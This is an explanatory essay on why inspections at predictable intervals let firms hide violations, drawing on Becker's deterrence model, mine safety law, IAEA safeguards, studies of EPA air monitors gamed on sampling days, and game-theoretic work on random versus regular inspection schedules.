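# Why inspections at fixed intervals miss hidden violations, and which monitoring designs catch them

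## How a known inspection date lets a violation be hidden

Regulators cannot watch every firm all the time, so they send inspectors to mines, kitchens and nuclear plants at intervals, and judge from those visits how the place runs on the days in between. Many of these are fixed-interval inspections, which are visits or measurements whose date the regulator announces or the firm can predict from the last one, such as monthly visits. They are easy to plan and treat every firm alike. Economists, environmental regulators and arms inspectors have all had to study whether they stop firms from breaking the rules, and lawmakers recently faced the same question when writing rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

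A factory that must run a filter on its chimney might save money by switching it off. If the inspector comes on the first of each month, the factory can switch the filter off on the second and on again just before the month ends. The inspector will find the filter working every time. After some years, the filter will have hardly run, but every inspection report will be clean and accurate.

The factory is engaged in covert non-compliance, which means breaking a rule in a way that it can stop, clean up or disguise before an inspector looks. Many violations can't be hidden this way. A hotel without a fire escape lacks one every day, and an owner who builds one before the inspector arrives has complied. How easily a firm can hide a violation depends on the evidence window, which is how long an inspector can still detect the violation after it stops.

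In a coal mine, a few minutes' warning can be enough to hide a violation. The US Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* section on mines forbids advance notice of a safety inspection. But inspectors still have to travel from the mine office to workings thousands of feet underground. The Press Herald reported in 2010 that a tip-off at the gate gave miners between ten minutes and an hour or so, enough to hide bad ventilation or a disabled methane monitor. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) found that the owner's staff at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine that exploded in April 2010, routinely warned miners underground when inspectors arrived. Even without knowing the date in advance, a firm can hide a violation if it learns of the visit early enough for the evidence to disappear before the inspector reaches it. A published schedule gives the firm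 weeks of warning.

### The deterrence condition

The usual way to think about whether a penalty deters comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated offenders as ordinary decision-makers. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the offender's utility function. The expected utility of the offence is then

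p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is just money, so the expression simplifies to Y − pf. If Y is the extra gain from breaking the rule rather than obeying it, deterrence requires that the chance of being caught times the penalty exceed Y.

Becker concluded from this that if offenders care only about the product pf, the cheapest policy is to let p fall towards zero and raise the fine to match. Raising p requires spending on police, courts and inspectors, while a higher fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. Becker did not think that actual offenders cared only about pf. Estimates for seven US felonies suggested that they usually responded more to the probability than to the punishment, which in the model means that they like risk. Still, the argument for rare inspections and heavy fines has an obvious appeal for a regulator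 with a small budget.

Becker defined p as the ratio of convictions to offences, an average over everything that offenders do. That average is good enough when an offender cannot tell a risky day from a safe one, but a firm that knows the inspection dates will commit its offences on the safe days. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) argues more generally that a firm that can predict when a visit is unlikely escapes much of the expected cost of a violation.

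### A worked example

Suppose a violation earns a firm $10,000 a day, its traces last three days, and an inspector comes at the end of every 30th day. Knowing the schedule, the firm violates for 27 days and then stops for three, so the traces are gone when the inspector arrives. The firm has earned $270,000 and pays no fine, and it does the same over the next 30 days.

No fine can stop this, because a firm that hides its violation has no chance of being caught, and so its expected penalty is zero. The fine only affects whether the firm bothers to hide. Violating all month would earn it 300,000 minus one fine, while the three clean days cost it 30,000 in lost earnings, so it hides only if the fine is above 30,000. Raising the fine beyond that, even from 40,000 to 40 million, doesn't change its behaviour.

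If visits are T days apart and the evidence window is w days, the firm violates for a share 1 − w/T of the time. More frequent visits therefore reduce the time in violation but don't eliminate it as long as T is greater than w.

| Days between visits | Visits a year (about) | Violating days per interval | Share of days in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 27 | 90% |
| 15 | 24 | 12 | 80% |
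| 10 | 37 | 7 | 70% |
| 6 | 61 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 122 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose a plant complies with the rules for only three days around each scheduled inspection. With an inspection every 30 days, it is in violation 90 percent of the time. Doubling the number of inspections lowers that share to 80 percent. To keep the plant compliant every day, the regulator would have to inspect it every three days, ten times as often as it did at first.

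Suppose the regulator keeps its original budget of about twelve visits a year but draws the dates by lot, so that every day carries a 1 in 30 chance of a visit, regardless of when earlier visits took place. Under this random inspection, knowing the date of the last visit doesn't help the firm predict the next one. The inspection hazard is the chance of an inspection today given the time since the last one. It is 1/30 every day under random inspection, whereas under the fixed schedule it is zero for 29 days and one on the thirtieth.

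A firm that violates continuously still gains 10,000 a day, but it now expects to lose one-thirtieth of the fine each day. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a fine of 300,000, so any larger fine deters the firm. The threshold is the same if the firm plans to violate until an inspector first catches it and comply from then on, because it waits 30 days on average for that visit and gains an average of 300,000 in the meantime.

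Shorter violations can be deterred with smaller fines. A single day's violation leaves traces that a visit on that day or either of the next two would find, so a firm that violates for n days in a row can be caught on n + 2 days. If every visit that finds traces brings a fine, the fine needed to deter the violation is 300,000 × n/(n + 2), which is 100,000 for one day and 250,000 for ten. A fine above 300,000 therefore deters every pattern of violation.

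The regulator pays for the same number of visits under the calendar and the lottery, and the average risk of discovery is about the same. A violation on a randomly chosen day has a 1 in 10 chance of discovery under the calendar (three days in thirty) and just under 1 in 10 under the lottery. The only difference is that the firm knows the inspection dates under the calendar, and removing that knowledge cuts the share of days it spends in violation from 90 percent to zero.

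The example rests on some generous assumptions. It assumes that the inspector always recognises traces that are present. If inspectors missed half of them, the fine under the lottery would have to double to 600,000, but nothing would change under the calendar, because there would be no traces to find. The example also assumes that the firm weighs gains and losses at face value. A firm that dreads large losses would give in to a smaller fine, and one that enjoys a gamble would need a bigger one. Finally, it assumes that no employee calls the regulator between visits, that stopping and restarting the violation costs nothing beyond the lost gain, and that the firm can pay 300,000. The last assumption is restrictive because statutes and bankruptcy both limit what a regulator can collect.

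That last assumption matters. If the law caps the fine at 200,000, a continuous violation under the lottery costs the firm an expected 6,667 a day and earns it 10,000, so the firm violates every day of the month. Under the calendar, it stopped for three days. Random timing with a weak fine therefore produces slightly more violation than fixed dates, although the regulator does find out about it.

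Some legislators have avoided fixed inspection dates from the start. In the US Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* title, Congress requires inspections of surface coal mines "on an irregular basis averaging not less than one partial inspection per month", without prior notice. If the rule were exactly one visit per calendar month instead of an average, a mine inspected on the third could commit violations for the rest of the month without facing another inspection. For underground mines that release the most methane, the US Code requires at least one spot inspection every five working days, also at irregular intervals.

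However, an unpredictable inspection date helps only if it stays secret. In March 2012, nearly two years after the Upper Big Branch explosion, the US Department of Labor reported that advance notice was still too common in the coalfields and that the penalties for giving it did not seem high enough to deter it. Tipping off a mine is itself an offence, so deterring it also depends on the gain, the penalty and the chance of detection.

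Even a little warning reduces the number of violations inspectors find. Los Angeles County inspects restaurants unannounced, but when several share a building, the inspector often visits more than one in a day, so all but the first can anticipate the visit. Makofske compared inspections of the same restaurants and found 7.75 percent more violations, and about 16 percent more of the most serious kind, when a restaurant was the only one in its building inspected that day. The study could not tell which restaurant was inspected first on shared days, so the results for those days include some restaurants that had no warning, and the true effect is probably larger. Air-pollution monitors that run on a published schedule allow a clearer test.

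### When fixed visits are enough

Some violations can't be hidden even when the firm knows the inspection date. The simplest case is a violation whose evidence lasts at least as long as the interval between inspections. If the evidence in the example lasted thirty days instead of three, the firm would have no safe day, and a monthly visit would catch any violation.

At a uranium enrichment plant, one kind of violation leaves lasting evidence, while another leaves evidence only briefly. These plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a low level for reactor fuel or a high level for weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that operators make only what they declare. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, by the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005), draws on Marvin Miller's analysis of what the inspectors'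 visits could detect. An operator that secretly made highly enriched uranium would almost unavoidably release particles that settle on surfaces near the centrifuges. Inspectors have swabbed for these particles since the mid-1990s, and stopping production before a visit does not remove them, so knowing the inspection date would hardly help the operator. But the schedule would help an operator that understated the plant's capacity, because it could wait for the inspectors to leave after their monthly visit and then feed in undeclared uranium to make extra reactor-grade material. In 2005 the IAEA had no procedure that would detect this.

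Fixed visits also work when hiding a violation costs more than the violation earns. Suppose the firm in the example must spend 150,000 to shut down and restart a furnace for each visit, and the fine is 300,000. With monthly visits, hiding still pays, since 27 days of violation bring in 270,000. With a visit every 15 days, the firm would earn only 120,000 between shutdowns, less than the 150,000 each one costs, so it stops violating. Doubling the visits barely helped when hiding was free. Before deciding whether a tighter schedule is worth the money, a regulator should find out how much the firm must spend to appear compliant on the day of a visit.

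Some violations take longer to complete than the gap between visits. The inspector does not need leftover traces to detect these, because a visit falls while the violation is still under way. The IAEA has based its inspection intervals on this idea.

### The nuclear agency's intervals

The agency's task is to verify that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, so its inspectors count and measure the material at declared sites. They look mainly for diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb and turns it into metal weapon parts. The agency's working figures for that amount are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. During that work, the material is missing from its recorded location. The state can return it before the inspectors come, but then it has no bomb. Inspections can therefore interrupt a diversion even when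 their dates are known, provided they are close enough together.

The IAEA calls the time needed to make the parts the conversion time. In its 2001 glossary, it wrote that the time to detect a diversion "should correspond approximately" to the conversion time, cautiously assuming that the state has every other component and facility ready. It used this guideline to derive timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors visit.

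| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same in irradiated (used) fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA kept the same conversion times in its 2022 edition. It applies the goals in full until it concludes that a state has no undeclared material, after which it allows itself more time.

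It makes sense to visit material less often when it needs more work. But in every row the goal is at least as long as the top of the conversion range, and for metal it is much longer. A state that took metal the day after a visit could, by the agency's own estimate, finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Cochran called this puzzling. He thought 7 to 10 days was realistic because he had worked out that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also noted that tight resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections below even the stated goals. However, conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly, and few states would have everything else ready. The one-month goal for metal looks like a compromise between what the rule implies and what the agency could get.

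Cochran also argued that even a week's warning is too short for the agency to report and for governments to put pressure on the state. The next inspection would probably reveal a diversion, since the material stays missing. But by then the state may have a weapon, and penalties that would have deterred it earlier may no longer be usable. For any violation that causes irreversible harm, the interval between inspections plus the time needed to respond must be no longer than the time the violation takes.

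A state can also hide missing material by borrowing, one of the concealment methods the IAEA lists. The state brings in material from another facility to fill the gap during an inspection, so inspectors count the same stock twice. A predictable inspection date makes this easy to arrange. The standard notice for routine inspections, at least 24 hours for plutonium and uranium enriched above 5 percent and a week for everything else, may also help.

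The agency counters borrowing by making its inspections less predictable. It can inspect several facilities at once or carry out some routine inspections without notice. At fuel fabrication plants, it uses short-notice random inspections. The operator files its operating data in an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive on randomly chosen dates to compare the plant with the entries. The operator therefore has to report its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them.

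None of this helps if the inspectors cannot get in. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) recounts that the agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the Israeli and US attacks of June 2025. By the end of July, the agency was telling Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium, due within a month, was overdue. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Stephanie Liechtenstein, Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the agency had still not been able to verify the near-weapons-grade stockpile, some seventeen months after inspectors last could.

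Most regulated firms do not need months to break a rule, and their violations often leave little evidence, so regulators have had to look for other remedies. Some have made inspection dates unpredictable, hired auditors whom the firm neither chooses nor pays, or installed instruments that measure continuously. Others have changed the incentives for firms and their employees by treating those who report themselves more leniently, setting larger penalties for larger violations, and rewarding insiders who come forward.

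## US air monitors that run every third or sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on fine particles in outdoor air, and state and local agencies check whether each area meets them. Many of their monitors draw air through a filter for 24 hours. A technician must then collect the filter and send it to a laboratory, so daily sampling is expensive. For decades, EPA has let many sites sample only every third, sixth or twelfth day. Until December 2024, it also posted the coming year's sampling dates on its website.

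Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) cites 1993 EPA figures that put the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling. Using the six-day schedule at roughly 600 sites saved about $12 million a year, while the whole particle network cost $48 million. Because six and seven share no common factor, the six-day cycle also samples each day of the week once every 42 days, so quiet Sundays don't distort the average. Random dates would prevent this distortion too, but they would make the technicians' rounds harder to plan.

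These monitors inspect the air at fixed intervals, and each filter collects particles only on the day it runs. By then, much of what a factory emitted the day before has drifted elsewhere. A polluter near a six-day monitor therefore needs to cut emissions only on sampling days to avoid detection.

The penalties for failing the annual standard are a good reason to hold back. In the years Zou studied, a county failed if its three-year average exceeded 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. EPA classes such a county as "nonattainment", and the state must write a plan to bring it back under the limit. Existing factories face stricter permits, more frequent inspections and larger fines. New ones must install whatever technology achieves the lowest emissions, regardless of cost. If the failure persists, EPA can block almost any highway project or grant in the area. Greenstone, List and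 Syverson, whom Zou cites, estimated that nonattainment cost US manufacturers about $20 billion in revenue a year. These penalties affect everyone in the county, including its government, rather than just the factory that caused a high reading.

### Checking the monitors from space

The monitors can't measure whether the air is worse on the days they are off, so Zou used a NASA satellite instrument that measures how much sunlight the particles in the air scatter and absorb. It takes one reading a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, for each square of ten by ten kilometres. The reading is a rough substitute for a filter on the ground because it covers the whole column of air up to the satellite, clouds block it, and it misses anything that happens at night. It can't be used to determine whether a county meets the standard. But these flaws affect monitored and unmonitored days alike, so they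 matter much less when comparing the two.

Zou compared pollution on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 at 1,193 sites, in 563 counties, with monitors that run every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. It returned to its usual level the day after sampling and did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

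Comparisons between inspected and uninspected days are often misleading because inspectors tend to come after something has gone wrong. Here, EPA set the monitoring dates before the year began, and neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle. The estimate stayed at 1.6 percent when Zou controlled for weather, season, day of the week and location.

Zou also looked for a pollution gap between sampling days and other days in places where nobody had a reason to time emissions around the sampling calendar. The most convincing test uses 490 six-day sites that closed during the period. The gap was 2.1 percent while the monitors were running, but after they closed, there was no gap at the same locations between the days on which they would have sampled and other days. There was also no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the six-day calendar but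 have no legal limit to enforce. Zou found no gap at sites that sample particles every day either, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 1.6 percent.

After a monitor closed, pollution rose by about 2 percent on the former sampling days and did not change significantly on other days. Polluters had therefore apparently been cutting back on sampling days without making up for it later, and pollution on the unmonitored days had been normal for the area.

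The gap varied widely between counties and months. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms, and there was no gap when that level had been far below 15. A gap of 1.6 percent would rarely change whether a county passes, but one of 7 percent could. If a monitor records an average of 14.5 micrograms on its sampling days, and the air is 7 percent worse on the other five days of each cycle, the true average is about 15.3 and a county that should fail passes. This is close to a worst case, since few counties would have such a large gap all year.

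### Who cuts the pollution

Local agencies seem better placed than individual factories to cause the gap, which appears to respond to the previous month's readings. Agencies see those readings, but factories rarely do. Agencies also forecast air quality, and their governments share the burden of nonattainment. A single factory achieves little by cleaning up for a day if its neighbours don't.

Zou looked for signs of their involvement in "Action Days", on which agencies warn the public of bad air and ask people to drive less and save energy. The records cover 346 cities and other areas from 2004 to 2013. A warning was 10 percent more likely to start on a sampling day than on another day. Since the chance of a warning on a given day was about 1 percent, this amounts to roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Zou found that traffic falls by 1.5 to 3 percent after a warning, and that the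 pollution gap was 5 to 7 percent in the six-day cycles that included one.

The well-timed warnings suggest that some local governments pay attention to the monitoring schedule, but a hundred warnings in ten years are too few to explain an average gap across more than a thousand sites. Zou thinks that these governments may also coordinate with industry, but has only indirect evidence. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have dirtier air, a history of nonattainment and at least one six-day monitor. They were also more likely to have many jobs in mining or in making wood products. Wood plants run at about 60 percent of capacity, the lowest rate among the polluting industries in the study, so they can put off a day's work cheaply. Coal power plants emit more particles, but they often run around the clock, so a one-day pause would be very costly.

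The cost of hiding may also explain why sampling more often seemed to help. At sites that sample every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. Pausing for every sampling day costs a plant twice as much there as on a six-day schedule, as with the furnace shutdowns in the worked example. But Zou found a significant response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor, so the shorter interval does not rule out gaming.

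### The Inspector General's evaluation

EPA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, found rather different results for more recent years. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. It used a model that combines satellite readings, weather data and ground monitors to estimate fine particles for each square kilometre. When sites were offline, the estimated pollution around them was about 9 percent (0.60 micrograms) higher at three-day sites and about 4 percent (0.28 micrograms) higher at daily sites. The analysis of six-day sites was inconclusive.

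| Sampling schedule | Extra pollution on scheduled off-days, 2001–2013 (satellite) | Extra pollution when offline for any reason, 2014–2020 (model) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| Every third day | 0.3%, not significant | About 9% |
| Every day | None found, using the six-day calendar | About 4% |

Zou found a clear gap only at six-day sites, the only group EPA OIG could draw no conclusion about. Some of this may reflect real changes. EPA lowered the annual limit to 12 micrograms in 2012, which gave more counties reason to worry, and the number of six-day sites was already falling.

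But the methods probably account for much of the difference. Zou sorted days by EPA's preset sampling calendar. EPA OIG sorted them by whether a site had reported data, so its offline days include breakdowns, maintenance and skipped samples. Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so the calendar can't explain their 4 percent gap. Outages may also be more common in some seasons and regions, and they can coincide with dirty air for innocent reasons. Zou's result hardly depended on statistical controls because the calendar is as good as random. Controls mattered more for EPA OIG's comparison, but it did not adjust for site, season or weather.

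EPA OIG's newer figures also include days with wildfires and other exceptional events, which EPA disregards when it judges compliance. The pollution model uses readings from ground monitors, and some of those readings are missing on the days when a site is offline, so the model might produce part of the gap. EPA OIG acknowledged that its simple regression, the skewed data and the outliers may make its estimates less accurate. The 9 percent figure therefore deserves less weight than Zou's 1.6 percent.

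EPA OIG's second analysis tested 877 sites one by one. It is harder to dismiss than the first, although it relies largely on the same model. Of the 423 intermittent sites, 151 (35.7 percent) had significantly worse air when they were offline, and only 17 had significantly better air. Random noise would have produced similar numbers of each. Of the 609 daily sites, 22 had significantly worse air when offline and 24 had significantly better air, so there is little sign that agencies generally switch off daily monitors when the air is bad.

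At 31 of the 173 sites where air was worse when the monitor was offline, adding the gap would put a site that now passes over the current annual limit of 9 micrograms, which EPA adopted in 2024. EPA OIG cautioned that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General. Industry representatives had also told the agency that plants wouldn't profit from tracking the monitors and adjusting production to them. That is plausible for a power plant, but less so for a partly idle sawmill.

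### Switching off monitors before bad air

A daily monitor can still miss a high-pollution day if someone turns it off. EPA typically requires data for only 75 percent of the scheduled days in each quarter, so a daily monitor can miss about 22 days. EPA leaves out the missing days when it calculates averages. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether agencies use this allowance to skip days when they expect high pollution.

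The research started with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. In September 2013, lane closures at the nearby George Washington Bridge caused days of traffic jams. The closures turned out to be political retribution, and the scandal became known as "Bridgegate". The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest outage in the decade since its installation. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The outage began three days before the lanes closed, which could be a coincidence or a sign that someone knew about the closures in advance.

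Mu and colleagues tested whether the monitor tended to miss high-pollution days by looking at 21 pollution alerts in Jersey City between 2007 and 2014. Agencies base alerts on their own forecasts, so an alert shows when they expected high pollution. The monitor normally produced data on 88 percent of scheduled days. This rate fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by almost 29 points on the alert day and the day before. When the researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4 percent of the trials produced a change as large as the real one over the week.

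They repeated the test on 1,359 monitors for six pollutants in 167 counties. Most monitors ran normally around alerts, but 11.7 percent showed a statistically significant change, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Many of the monitors could therefore have been flagged by chance, but chance doesn't explain the total number flagged or their locations. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60 percent of the flagged monitors. In Phoenix, 23 of the 86 monitors tested were flagged, while Chicago and Philadelphia had very few. Monitors in nonattainment counties were also considerably more likely to be flagged.

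Mu and colleagues used readings from neighbouring monitors to estimate pollution on the days the flagged monitors had missed. About 23 percent of those days would have had fine-particle levels above 15 micrograms, and very dirty days were more common among them than among the recorded days. At the other monitors, pollution was similar on missing and recorded days. Researchers have found similar signs of selective reporting in Chinese air data.

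EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. If so, the maintenance caused the monitors to miss the peak. A shutdown for maintenance biases the average as much as one meant to hide pollution, so EPA has reason to correct the data without first establishing anyone's motives.

EPA OIG describes a preliminary EPA analysis from 2022 that showed a smaller version of the pattern. Data were missing more often on high-pollution days than on other days at 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites, but not across the network as a whole. Ordinary audits are unlikely to find these sites. An agency that misses a sample enters a code for the reason, and EPA lets the agency decide how to interpret the codes. When EPA audited the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency in 2024, it examined about 20 data points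 in detail. EPA OIG estimated that the agency submits about 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers. EPA OIG found no improper use of the codes, but EPA checks so few data points that it would probably miss any.

### Hiding the calendar and screening the sites

EPA accepted two recommendations from its Inspector General, the first of which was to restrict access to the sampling calendar. In December 2024, EPA decided to stop posting new calendars and to share them only with air agencies and others who need them. EPA's *Sampling Schedule Calendar* page, last updated in October 2025, refers visitors to its regional contacts for dates from 2025 onwards.

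This probably achieves little, because the same page still offers the calendars for 2015 to 2024 and the dates follow a strict cycle. Unless EPA has since shifted the cycle, anyone can count forward three or six days at a time from the last sampling date of 2024. Local agencies also still receive the new calendar, and Zou found the timing of their warnings suspicious.

Random inspection would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. Zou considered drawing the dates at random and announcing them at short notice, but technicians have to set up and collect the filters, and laboratories have to process them. EPA could instead draw a year's dates in advance, though local agencies would then know them and might tell local polluters.

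The second recommendation was to screen the network regularly, using satellite or modelled data to find sites where the air gets worse when the monitor is off. EPA promised an internal screening tool for fine particles by 30 January 2026, but it is unclear whether the agency met that deadline. Such a tool could be more useful than a secret calendar because it covers the days that the monitors miss. Its data only have to be precise enough for EPA to identify sites that deserve a closer look, not to prove a violation. Local agencies would also have less to gain from reducing pollution only on sampling days if they expected questions about the other days.

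Mu and colleagues propose that EPA also replace missing readings with estimates instead of ignoring them. An agency would then gain little by switching off its monitor on a smoky day. US rules for power plants already require a similar substitution, using high values when a smokestack monitor loses too much data.

Continuous monitors, which measure particles automatically and need no laboratory for most samples, may eventually make sampling schedules unnecessary. According to EPA OIG, they cost more to buy than filter-based monitors, but as of January 2025 they averaged about $22,000 a year, compared with $41,000. This largely removes the financial argument for sampling every few days. Between 2014 and 2023, the share of fine-particle sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58 to 20 percent, leaving 193 such sites. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal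 agencies for Congress, recommended that EPA draw up a plan to modernise the whole air-monitoring network. GAO's *EPA Priority Recommendations* (2026) still listed that plan as outstanding in June.

Continuous monitoring also has a weakness if the polluter can watch the readings. In 2017, the Texas environmental agency supplied a company with state air monitoring data at five-minute intervals. EPA OIG cites a national news organisation's allegation that the company used the data to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings under the limit.

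## Regular or random timing: the models and the evidence from US nursing homes

Random inspection dates deter a firm only if the regulator keeps inspecting. In the worked example, a 1 in 30 chance of an inspection each day and a fine above $300,000 kept the firm compliant all month. The inspectors would have found no violations, and a regulator with other uses for the money might have stopped inspecting. Once the firm noticed, it would have had no reason to comply. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which the firm and the regulator each act on what they expect the other to do.

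### The inspection game

Suppose that every day the firm decides whether to violate and the regulator decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. As in Becker's model, a violation earns the firm Y, and a firm caught violating pays a fine f, which is larger than Y. For simplicity, the evidence lasts only for the day. A visit costs the regulator c and prevents the harm h from a violation that day, where h is larger than c.

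| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm: Y − f; regulator: −c | Firm: Y; regulator: −h |
| Firm complies | Firm: 0; regulator: −c | Firm: 0; regulator: 0 |

If the regulator inspects every day, the firm complies. But inspecting a compliant firm wastes money, so the regulator stops, the firm starts to violate, and the regulator has a reason to inspect again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both choose at random, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

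Let p be the chance of an inspection. The firm is indifferent between violating and complying when p = Y/f, the gain divided by the fine, which is the deterrence condition with an equals sign. It would violate every day at any lower p and never at any higher p. Let v be the chance of a violation. A visit costs the regulator c, while staying away leads to an average loss of vh, so the regulator is indifferent between the two when v = c/h.

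With the earlier gain of $10,000 a day and a fine of $300,000, the regulator inspects on one day in thirty. If a visit costs $2,000 and an undetected violation does $20,000 of harm, the firm violates on one day in ten.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, concluded that in the equilibrium of this kind of game, the size of the fine has no effect on how often people break the rules. It affects only how often the regulator inspects. If lawmakers double the fine to $600,000, the firm at first complies more. The regulator then finds that its visits catch too few violations to justify their cost and cuts them back, until it inspects on one day in sixty and the firm again violates on one day in ten. The regulator spends about $33 a day less on visits, but this saving is offset by about $33 a day more in harm from violations that it no longer catches.

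Tsebelis accused economists such as Becker of a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Police patrol less when drivers slow down, so a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, the way someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain. *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* (Tsebelis 1991) makes the same objection to economic models in which firms comply more when fines go up.

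The evidence for this is thin. Tsebelis pointed to a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which could not confirm that heavier penalties reduce crime. But lawmakers often raise penalties because crime is rising, which could hide a deterrent effect.

The result also depends on what the regulator gains from catching a violator. Suppose the agency in the example keeps the fines it collects. Each successful visit then brings in $300,000 as well as preventing the harm, and the violation rate that leaves the agency indifferent becomes c/(h + f), or about 0.6 percent. Doubling the fine roughly halves this rate. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) obtained the original result from two richer models, but also discussed models of the same game that lead to different conclusions.

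The formula for violations suggests that a government can reduce them by making inspections cheaper. If a visit cost $1,000 instead of $2,000, the firm would violate on one day in twenty. The same would happen if the agency cared twice as much about the harm.

### What commitment changes

So far, the regulator has been free to reconsider every day, but it does far better if it can commit to a strategy. Suppose it announces that it will inspect each day with a probability slightly above 1 in 30, whatever it finds, and the firm believes it. The firm's best response is to comply every day. Violations fall from 10 percent of days to zero, and the regulator's average loss falls from $2,000 a day to about $67, the daily cost of one visit a month. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this kind of commitment "leadership" in *Inspection games*.

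The number of visits hardly changes. The firm complies because it knows that the regulator won't inspect less often after a run of clean inspections. Heavier fines also become useful again, since a regulator that keeps its word can double the fine and halve the visits without reducing compliance.

Committing to a fixed number of visits is less effective, because the firm can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) models an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the firm obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, it can break them without risk of inspection until the period ends.

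If an inspector visits once per calendar year, and a firm loses as much from a caught violation as it gains from a successful one, von Stengel's solution gives the visit a 1 in 13 chance of falling in each month from January to November and a 2 in 13 chance of falling in December. A firm visited in March can then violate without being caught until New Year. On average, a firm has about five months a year without risk of inspection, even though it cannot predict the date of the visit. To avoid this, the regulator has to leave some chance of a second visit soon after the first, as US mining law does.

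### Effort and information

Regulators inspect firms both to deter violations and to learn how well they are doing. Regulators often publish the results so that customers can choose between firms. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out how the best timing depends on which purpose matters more.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low, and the public learns which only when the regulator inspects. Between inspections, the firm earns more when the public thinks high quality is more likely. There are no fines. Quality can change at random moments, and the harder the firm is working at such a moment, the more likely its quality is to be high afterwards. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule that keeps the firm working at full effort.

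Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. If that inspection is τ years away, the firm discounts the reward by a factor of

e^(−(r + λ)τ),

where r is its interest rate and λ is the rate at which quality is likely to change. The average of this factor over all the possible inspection dates has to stay above a threshold, which is higher when effort costs more. Otherwise the firm slacks off. The condition has to hold on every day of the cycle, including the day after a visit.

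Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and the threshold is one half. With regular visits, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To motivate the firm even then, the regulator has to come every 36 weeks, or 1.44 times a year. As the next visit approaches, the incentive grows well beyond what is needed, and the excess is wasted. If visits come at random with a constant hazard, the expected wait is the same every day, and so is the incentive. An average of one visit a year is then enough, 31 percent fewer than with regular visits. Varas and colleagues prove that a constant hazard is the cheapest way to maintain effort when information has no value of its own.

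A regulator that cares only about information should space its visits evenly. Just after an inspection it knows the firm's quality, so returning a week later would add almost no information, but that knowledge goes out of date as quality changes. Random timing sends inspectors back to some firms too early and leaves others unvisited for years, so regular inspections provide more information for the same money.

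When both purposes matter, the best schedule may combine the two. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a fixed period after each visit, inspects some firms as soon as that period ends, and visits the rest at random with a constant hazard. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator could do this with two lists. Recently inspected firms go on a list that inspectors ignore. When a firm's time there is up, it either gets an inspection or moves to a list from which the regulator draws names at random. With the numbers from the example, all three of these schedules keep the firm working:

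| Schedule | Timing of the next visit | Average visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Every 36 weeks | 1.44 |
| Mixed | None for 16 weeks; then 35 percent of firms at once, the rest at random | 1.05 |
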